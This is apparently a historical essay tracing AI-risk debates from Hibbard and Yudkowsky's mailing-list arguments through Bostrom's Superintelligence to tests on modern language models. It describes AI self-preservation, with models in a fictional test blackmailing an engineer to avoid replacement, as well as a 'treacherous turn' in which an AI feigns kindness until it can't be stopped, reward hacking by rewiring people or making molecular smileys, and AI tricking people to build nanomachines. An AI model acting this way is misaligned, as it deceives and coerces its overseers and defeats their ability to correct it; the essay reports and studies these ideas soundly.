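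Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each child and gives her attention where it is needed. He wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, because nobody would understand its thoughts well enough to notice when those interests conflicted with ours. He also disagreed with Leitl about uploading. Leitl trusted minds that had started out human, but Hibbard thought people were too selfish for superintelligence and wanted uploads to accept the same hard-wired love as a condition of getting a larger mind.

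### Values from other values

In May 2003, Hibbard attacked the Institute's design in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He complained that its recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness partly by what all humans have in common, which an AI could work out only after studying a great many minds, when it would already be superintelligent. Until then its values would be those its programmers gave it, and Hibbard expected the programmers' employers to choose them.

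Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that, to work, it would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things that exist in the world, information the AI receives, and computations it can perform. He was alarmed that he did not yet have such a description.

Durant Schoon, another poster, defended the Institute's approach. He argued that an AI that understood why its values were good could reconstruct them if they became corrupted, while one that merely had them might follow them too literally and send out tiny robots to drug everyone into bliss. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. An AI that judges its own values needs a standard to judge them by, and somebody has to supply that standard.

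Hibbard was right about this, and Yudkowsky had conceded it in his book by requiring some correct moral content at the start. But someone also has to tell the machine what counts as happiness, and Hibbard proposed to do so with examples.

### Tiny smiles

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a machine trained on the signs of happiness might produce the signs without the happiness. In May 2003 he wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's machine. He said the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with mannequins, and by then it would be too late.

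Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that linked happiness to family, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness and addiction. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The reply assumes what he needed to show, because Hibbard rejects the recording out of care for his wife, and a machine that cares about the sound would not have that reason.

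The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. He quoted the 2001 article and asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared this outcome to a story about an army neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. He retold the story at length in *Magical Categories* in 2008, warning that it might not be true. In the story, researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

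Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and that he had changed his design in 2004. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser better than any human, which pictures of smiley faces would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), his summary of the dispute, Hibbard added that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

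Yudkowsky answered that the problem affected learning from labelled examples in general, and that even a galaxy-sized network would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He wrote that the AI would not check its code and hand it back if it was wrong: "The AI *is* the code." He argued that an immature AI could not make molecular smileys, so nobody would have taught it that they did not count. Once it could make them, trillions of smileys would outweigh a few frowning programmers.

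In his next message, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as someone wants. Any AI can see that a smiley and a smiling person are different. The examples still leave open which side of the line the smiley belongs on, as two possible rules show:

| Item | Label in training | Rule 1: a person is smiling | Rule 2: something has the shape of a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
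| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning person | No | No | No |
| Boat | No | No | No |
| Molecular smiley | Never shown | No | Yes |

Both rules fit the training perfectly, and so do an enormous number of others. A picture made of three black or white pixels has 2³, or 8, possible forms, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways of sorting those forms into "smile" and "not a smile". If someone labels five of the eight forms, eight of the 256 ways still fit the labels. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 2^65,536 possible forms, so no set of examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. How the AI sorts the rest depends on how it generalises.

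Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not hold for his own 2001 design, in which "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness and engineers then hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent mind. That mind could know exactly what people mean by a smile and still be scored by the simple recogniser. Hibbard had written in 2003 that "Values and intelligence are independent", but in 2012 he still argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, replied in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that "capability does not imply motivation".

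Hibbard's complaint about primitive networks is stronger. Yudkowsky showed that labels alone do not determine which rule a machine will learn, but he did not show that a good learner would choose the wrong one. Children learn what a smile is from a limited number of examples, and they do not confuse drawings with people. Hibbard argued that people agree on such categories well enough to understand one another, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. Whether machines do generalise this way is an empirical question, which researchers can now investigate using systems trained on human feedback.

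### The 2004 design

*Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, which Hibbard published in 2004, replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that kept learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. Another would learn how to act, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. During the 2006 exchange Hibbard repudiated hard-wiring and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the new version.

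Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He thought the new machine might fill the world with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" He said he had quoted the 2001 article because his editors wanted named opponents, and most people who held such views had expressed them only in conversation or by e-mail. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response.

The change made a difference because people can tell the machine that something new, such as a molecular smiley, does not count as happiness. But they have to see the smiley before the machine makes trillions of them, and the machine must not control their answers. The design is also circular, because the people whose agreement counts are those the machine currently recognises as human. If it mistook mannequins for people, it would include their supposed agreement when deciding what happiness was.

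Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack the strongest version of the idea. In that version, the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any human, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learn what made each person happy in the long term. It would treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky dismissed these details as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

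Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, answered the challenge by saying the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that this was not what people meant by long-term life satisfaction, which includes love, activity and meaningful work. He asked why the AI would do something that Powell could clearly see people would not want. Powell answered that he cared what people said they wanted, while the AI would care only about what made them happy.

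Powell's objection was the most damaging. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his AI would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He found the same error in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications. Yudkowsky had already described this failure in his example of the AI that plans to rewire its programmer's brain. It could happen even with an accurate recogniser, because the altered people really would show every sign of satisfaction. Hibbard never accepted the argument about smiles and called it moot.

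By 2006 Yudkowsky could not think offhand of a positive proposal in his own *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a derivation of a standard result in mathematics.

### A law for learning machines

Hibbard cared at least as much about politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and to belong to companies and governments. Companies would design them to pursue profit, and governments to pursue political and military power. He thought only a public movement like those for consumer safety and the environment could force these organisations to protect everyone.

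In a message later that month, Hibbard considered three policies. Prohibiting AI, as Joy wanted, would mean halting technological progress worldwide, and voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. Allowing AI without regulation would almost certainly produce an unsafe AI, and voters would be too frightened to tolerate the lack of regulation once machines began to surprise them. He called the third policy, allowing AI but regulating it, the best of several bad choices. He did not want any rules until machines showed real intelligence, which he thought was decades away.

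The Institute argued against regulation partly because it feared that rules would hold back careful projects and let careless ones win. Hibbard answered that illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could fund a safe project on the scale of its defence budget, then about $400 billion a year.

Yudkowsky denied that there was anything to fight over. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that anyone who knew how to give an AI whatever values they chose could give it values that represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that such a person would do something "so small and mean" as using it for private gain. This shows that a skilled builder could act fairly, but Hibbard's question was whether the builder's employer would, and Yudkowsky's only answer was his faith in the builder's character.

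Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation, saying that no supporter of regulation had ever managed it. Hibbard replied with a draft that required any machine that could learn and perform at least *N* operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial value. Experts in human behaviour would train the recogniser. He guessed that *N* might be 10¹⁵, about 25 times the speed of a Japanese supercomputer he had named as one likely site for the first machine intelligence. Harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

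Hibbard offered two ways to enforce his proposal. Under the strict one, only a government project could build such machines. The milder one would license private teams if they accepted inspectors and convinced them that their designs complied. In both cases the authorities would concentrate on hardware, because many people own chips but few own chip factories. Chips faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

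Hibbard listed ways the plan might fail. Goertzel's AI project, Novamente, might reach human level with only 10¹¹ operations a second, 10,000 times below the limit and achievable on a single unrestricted chip, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations. Hibbard also assumed that chips would stop improving at about 10¹² operations a second. A single AI training chip now performs about 10¹⁵ at low precision, so regulators would have had to revise the limits repeatedly.

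The hardware controls met Yudkowsky's challenge because officials can count chips and inspect factories, but the rule about values did not. Yudkowsky said that if he were given to regulating, he would ban Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Given what Hibbard conceded in 2012, his law would have required every legal project to repeat his mistake.

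### Voters and the speed of the Singularity

The exchange also became a quarrel about democracy. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so trusting them with the Singularity made no sense. Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and for ordinary people, and said it reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

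The charge fits Atkins's message better than Yudkowsky's, which was mainly about competence. But voters do not need algebra to help decide whose interests a machine should serve, just as they do not need to understand nuclear reactors to decide whether to build them. Hibbard pointed out that Americans had in effect made that decision about reactors.

Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would take off. He wrote that a soft takeoff would allow time for regulation and careful peer review, unlike a hard one. The Institute was preparing for a hard takeoff and Hibbard for a soft one. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because he thought even a superhuman mind would need long experience to acquire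 good judgement. Yudkowsky had already said that if AIs could not rapidly improve themselves, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics".

Speed also matters to the argument about smiles. Yudkowsky's machine is fatal because it goes from harmless to all-powerful before anyone can correct it. In a slow takeoff, people might catch an AI drugging its first hundred patients and retrain it, unless it had learned to wait until nobody could stop it.

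Hibbard kept campaigning. In May 2006, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that a conference on the Singularity had no speaker in favour of regulation, and suggested Hughes. Despite their disagreement, the Institute gave him a prize for a safety paper and made him a research associate in December 2012, according to the list of his work he keeps in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. He told Muehlhauser that year that he still worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and served only them.

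## 2004 to 2014: from building an AI to warning about one

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted someone to build an AI as fast as possible, because he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone if no one did. By 2006, when he and Hibbard argued about smiley faces, he thought a carelessly built AI would kill everyone. The Institute, which he had founded to write a seed AI, now spent much of its effort on conferences and essays, and from 2013 it concentrated on mathematics.

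### How the main fear changed

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that his early faith in the morality of superintelligences came from a "huge philosophical blunder" he had made at sixteen. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty, around the time he began *Creating Friendly AI*. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described a further step in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised what it would have done.

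This undermined his argument for speed. The worked example in his Plan assumed an even chance that the Powers would treat people well. On that assumption, caution was the better choice if a world with neither nanowar nor a Singularity was worth more than a sixth as much as a good Singularity. If a hastily built AI has only a 1 per cent chance of sparing people, the threshold falls to a third of 1 per cent, and almost any hope of surviving without the AI is a reason to wait until someone knows how to build it properly.

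Meanwhile, Drexler was trying to calm the fear of grey goo that his own book had started. On 9 June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Treder (2004) announced the paper that day in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, posted to the successor to the Extropians list. Drexler and Phoenix argued that machines unable to copy themselves could manufacture things from molecules more simply and efficiently. They also argued that nobody would make runaway machines by accident, because building them would take deliberate and difficult engineering. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the scare had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

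Competition had worried Yudkowsky since November 1999, when he dropped accidental goo from his argument and kept nanowar. The 2004 paper did not ease that fear, and in 2008 he still worried "a great deal" about nanotechnological weapons. He moved AI to the top of his list because he now thought it far more dangerous.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay was about what goal a Friendly AI should have, which he considered only one of three problems. Another was keeping the goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself. The hardest was designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by default. He warned readers that arguing about the goal was easy and fun, and compared it to planning a victory party before anyone had a chance of winning.

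His proposal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. Yudkowsky called what Fred would have chosen his "volition". He wanted the AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole. By this he meant what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they hoped to be and had grown up "farther together". Each part of the description does a different job:

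- Knowing more corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the box.
- Thinking faster lets people find better ways of getting what they want.
- Being more the people they wished they were removes desires they would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and also hopes to outgrow hatred, the AI should not count the murder as his wish.
- Growing up farther together means that the AI should model people influencing one another, and not a person thinking alone in a padded cell.

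The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, taking into account how strong and clear they were as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, though Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing them.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that people's distant future selves, too alien for anyone now to understand, would probably value cheesecake enormously. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they had. He also thought that a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate.

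He did not intend this procedure to govern permanently. It would first find out what people wanted in its place, and might then replace itself or disappear. He considered this way out essential because other proposals relied on the programmers choosing the right moral principles at the first attempt. In his example, human values have 245 components and the programmers give the AI rough copies of ten. The AI disregards the other 235, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

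The escape route works only if the first version is good enough to recognise a better one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and conceded that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final results. The programmers could therefore decide humanity's future through a technical choice, even if they gave themselves no special vote. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: such a program would be very difficult to write, and human values might not converge. If they do not, a cautious AI would have little permission to act, and might leave people unprotected against a less cautious AI that came after it.

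Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal better than the Institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", but complained that it still didn't deal enough with politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky called part of his own essay on the proposal obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a pleasant place to live.

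He did not expect most careless builders to get far enough for these questions to matter. He thought someone who chose an AI's morals foolishly would probably make technical mistakes too, and their AI would fill the solar system with molecular smiley faces.

### The argument from the space of possible minds

Yudkowsky (2006) made his fullest case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter appeared two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

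Yudkowsky began the chapter's argument by pointing out how little people know about a machine if they know only that it is an AI. He wrote that all human minds fit into a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People therefore cannot predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place. This argument is often shortened to the claim that most possible goals are bad for people, but Yudkowsky did not base it on how many goals are harmful, and he warned against generalising about all possible minds.

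People cannot predict what an AI will do from its abilities alone. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would do so only if it wanted to. Yudkowsky called the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". He found it both in the fear that a powerful AI would choose to exterminate people and in the hope that it would choose to cure them.

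The danger comes from what a very powerful AI does while pursuing some other goal. An AI that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system will kill people unless its choices specifically take account of what happens to them. It would do this even without hating them, he wrote, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else. One example is the machine that destroys the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

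The size of the space of possible minds does not show how dangerous a real AI would be, because engineers do not pick minds at random. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms, yet factories make them every day. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that hitting such a small target requires a designer. His argument is strong against anyone who expects an intelligent machine to be kind automatically, but weaker against builders who deliberately train a machine to be kind, since the outcome depends on how well the training works.

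Yudkowsky also argued that the AI might become powerful too suddenly for anyone to correct it. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite gradually, but the reaction sustained itself only after the pile passed a threshold. Each fission then caused 1.0006 more on average, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. The analogy shows that a sudden jump can follow from gradual work, but nobody had measured the equivalent number for an AI. He and Hanson debated the question at length in late 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

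Yudkowsky's argument again involved nanotechnology, this time as the AI's tool. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined such an AI working out how proteins fold and e-mailing designs to laboratories that make DNA to order. It would then pay, blackmail or trick someone into mixing the results to make primitive nanomachines, and use those to build better ones. He thought the AI might reach full molecular nanotechnology in about a week. He also worried that nanotechnology would produce computers so powerful that someone could create an AI by brute force, without understanding it.

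He still wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, but he no longer thought that almost any Singularity would be good enough. He wrote that it was acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, but not to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI.

He still did not support regulation. He thought a plan that needed everyone's cooperation was unworkable, and one that needed a majority would take decades. He considered raising $100 million for a project hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics. He therefore preferred a plan that one capable group could carry out, even though that group would have to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt. In 2000 he had wanted his supporters to fight any regulation of AI. He now doubted that limits on supercomputers would do much good, but said he would not try hard to oppose them, because a Friendly AI project would not rely on brute force.

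### From software to conferences and mathematics

The Institute's stated aims moved in the same direction:

| Year | What the Institute aimed to do |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Build a safe advanced AI |
| 2004 | Raise money, assemble a team, solve the technical problems and start a superintelligence |
| 2010 | Reduce the risk of a catastrophe through research, education and conferences |
| 2013 | Concentrate on technical research, mainly the mathematics of Friendly AI |

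In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the necessary research, so it would try to start research programmes that others could continue. They also warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be kind until it was powerful enough to stop.

For several years, much of the Institute's work was recruitment. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking, written for the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, also brought many readers to the subject of AI risk.

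By the end of 2012 the Institute thought it had attracted enough people. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser, the Institute's director since 2011, declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The Institute had published more than 30 research papers, and he planned to spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. It had also just sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The Institute then changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January that the sale had led to the new name, because the two organisations had agreed to the change so that people would stop confusing them.

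The new research began small. MIRI (2013) reported that its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012, lasted eight days and had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

This was a large change for Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had distrusted mathematics as a way to understand intelligence. In the 2008 chapter he pointed to engineers who use computer-checked proofs to verify chips with 155 million transistors. A checked proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten, and he hoped an AI could check changes to its own code in the same way.

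Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the reason in 2010. An AI might change itself a million times in a row, and none of those changes could be allowed to have a catastrophic effect. If each change had a one in a million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Raising that to 99 per cent would mean cutting the risk from each change to about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing cannot show that a machine cleverer than its testers is that reliable.

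A consistent mathematical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that acts only on proof may be unable to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. At the workshop, the four tried to get around related limits by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Christiano was still developing this work almost a year later. Yudkowsky's next job was to write down the open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and the workshops.

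Proofs of this kind help only if somebody builds an AI whose goals are written down precisely enough to prove things about. They also don't establish whether the goal is good, since an AI could preserve a disastrous goal perfectly through a million changes.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and enjoyed the Summits, but he was still trying to build an AI himself. In October 2010 he published an essay, also carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who succeeded in building an advanced AI without a proof of its Friendliness would be "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he put one together from conversations and scattered writings:

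1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will not be able to stop it.
4. Unless the AI is provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

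Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises, but he did not accept the premises. He thought the point about random minds was irrelevant because nobody would build a mind at random. He considered human values fairly robust, since they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could say what a proof of Friendliness would be, since a proof about the real world depends on assumptions about it. He wanted researchers to build early AIs, experiment on them and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results.

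Some readers replied that Goertzel's position was unstable. If he was confident that his AI would have the right goals before it took off, he was trying to build a Friendly AI, and the dispute was about whether his method would work. If he wasn't, they said, he was taking the risk the Institute warned about. Goertzel acknowledged that advanced AI carried significant risks. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) also began by agreeing on a good deal, including that humanity was on a risky course.

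Goertzel's doubts mainly weaken the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Leaving aside the claim about a random mind, the argument has three uncertain steps. Each would need a probability of about 97 per cent, given the ones before it, for disaster to be 90 per cent likely. If each has a probability of 70 per cent, the chance of disaster is about 34 per cent. Someone could reject the "Scary Idea" because 34 per cent is far from certain, and still think that building an AI without better safeguards would be reckless.

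### Karnofsky and the tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, looked at the Institute as a possible recipient of donations. GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence that they do good. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but it did not consider the Institute a strong choice for donors.

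Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, went further, arguing that the Institute's arguments would increase the risk of an AI disaster if people accepted them. The Institute wanted a theory so reliable that someone could hand great power to an AI built on it. Karnofsky thought any such AI would be extraordinarily dangerous, because the theory might contain an undiscovered mistake. He also thought the Institute's picture of the future required more separate assumptions than it seemed to.

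*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique that sets out his alternative. Google Maps is much better than a person at planning routes, but it only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow them. Karnofsky called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. He thought a very advanced AI could work the same way, and that people could use it to study the dangers of building an agent.

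That June, Yudkowsky replied that nobody could check every consequence of a superintelligence's plan for curing a disease the way a driver can check a route on a map. The program would have to choose which few plans to show from an enormous number, so somebody would still have to define which results were good. It would also have to predict how people would react to its report. If it scored reports by those reactions, it might favour persuasive ones over accurate ones. He concluded that making such a tool safe would require much of the same knowledge as making a Friendly AI.

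Vinge had made a similar point in 1993 with the prisoner whose "helpful advice" leads to his own freedom. But Karnofsky's tool has the advantage that people can examine each plan before acting on it, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake while it is still small. They lose that advantage if they stop reading the plans. Someone in a hurry could connect the tool to a program that carries out whatever the tool recommends, and would gain a lead over more careful rivals.

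Karnofsky also doubted that the Institute was competent enough for its task. Muehlhauser largely agreed about its past. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or, as with his argument about tool AI, mistaken but never clearly answered in the Institute's writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was going through "comprehensive changes". Karnofsky counted this frankness in the Institute's favour. He later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

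### *Superintelligence*

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, putting the misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In 2014, as a professor at Oxford, he published *Superintelligence*, a whole book about the risk he had ranked fourth. It reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August.

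Bostrom made the movement's arguments more carefully. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make a machine kind. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he expected machines with very different goals to share subgoals such as staying in existence. He warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak because doing so served its purposes, then turn on people once they could no longer stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn", and it resembles the "Nightmare Scenario" in *Creating Friendly AI*.

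Bostrom compared two broad ways of controlling such a machine, limiting what it could do, for example by confining it, and shaping its goals. He expected limits to help only for a time, and examined several ways of giving an AI good goals, including coherent extrapolated volition. He still saw a case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but weighed it against the value of having more time to solve the control problem.

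In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, an article on Bostrom's book and two other works, Goertzel (2015) found that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at the same time. He objected most to what he took to be the practical conclusion, that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps allow only a small group of approved researchers to develop it.

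## 2015 to 2026: the early technical claims and the evidence from real systems

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody had a machine on which to test his arguments or Yudkowsky's. Both men had mostly imagined an AI whose programmers deliberately gave it a goal. The systems that followed learned most of their behaviour from examples. Researchers could run experiments on them, and some of those experiments bear directly on the debates from the mailing lists.

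### From written goals to trained networks

The change began around 2012, when faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks. The behaviour of such a network depends on a huge number of values that nobody sets by hand. A training procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's output fits the examples. According to Burden et al., the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2010, then about every six months until around 2015.

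A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet a useful assistant. *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, quotes Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who explain that predicting "the next token on a webpage from the internet" is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

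To close this gap, developers turned to human feedback, a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. People compare two answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent if A scores two points more. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

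This resembles Hibbard's plan, in which one machine learned to recognise human happiness and another learned to produce it. A fixed reward model is like his 2001 design, and one that developers keep retraining on new human judgements is like his 2004 design.

Safety research became more practical in the same years. In 2016 six researchers, among them Christiano, who had attended the Institute's first workshop, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote mainly about ordinary accidents, and their running example was a cleaning robot:

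- It might knock over a vase because the shortest path runs through it.
- If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might shut its eyes.
- Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- It might try out a new way of mopping on an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

The example of the vase resembles Yudkowsky's example of the refrigerator on the third floor, and the robot with its eyes shut resembles Eurisko's rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. Unlike the earlier work, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed experiments that people could run on existing systems.

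Language models also removed an obstacle that Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2001, when no program could form a concept such as "Fulfill user requests". A language model can discuss that concept at length. Burden et al. report an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that ability and alignment are less separate than early writers supposed, because understanding what an operator intends is part of what people mean by intelligence. But a model can describe good behaviour accurately and still behave badly, so researchers have to test how it behaves.

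### Motives that nobody meant to put in

Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would not be selfish or resentful unless someone made it so. He guaranteed that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make self-justifying speeches, because only film villains do that. He expected that a seed AI would have searched the internet's archives and found thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans retaliate. Except in one footnote, he assumed it would learn this as a fact about humans, not as a way to behave.

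Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested something close to this in 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests and the company's response to the results. In one fictional scenario, a model handles e-mail for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that its superiors have approved its replacement and that the man who is about to wipe it is having an affair. It can accept the decision or blackmail him. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, gives a rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

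One model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was an "ethical gray area", then went ahead because being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests. This closely resembles the self-justification Yudkowsky had ruled out. But he had also predicted that a machine with almost any goal would reason this way, since it cannot pursue the goal if it no longer exists. The blackmail alone therefore does not show that the model had acquired a human wish to survive.

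Kutasov and colleagues considered two possible causes of this behaviour. Their later training might have accidentally rewarded it, either in the part meant to make the model safe or in the part meant to make it capable. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own.

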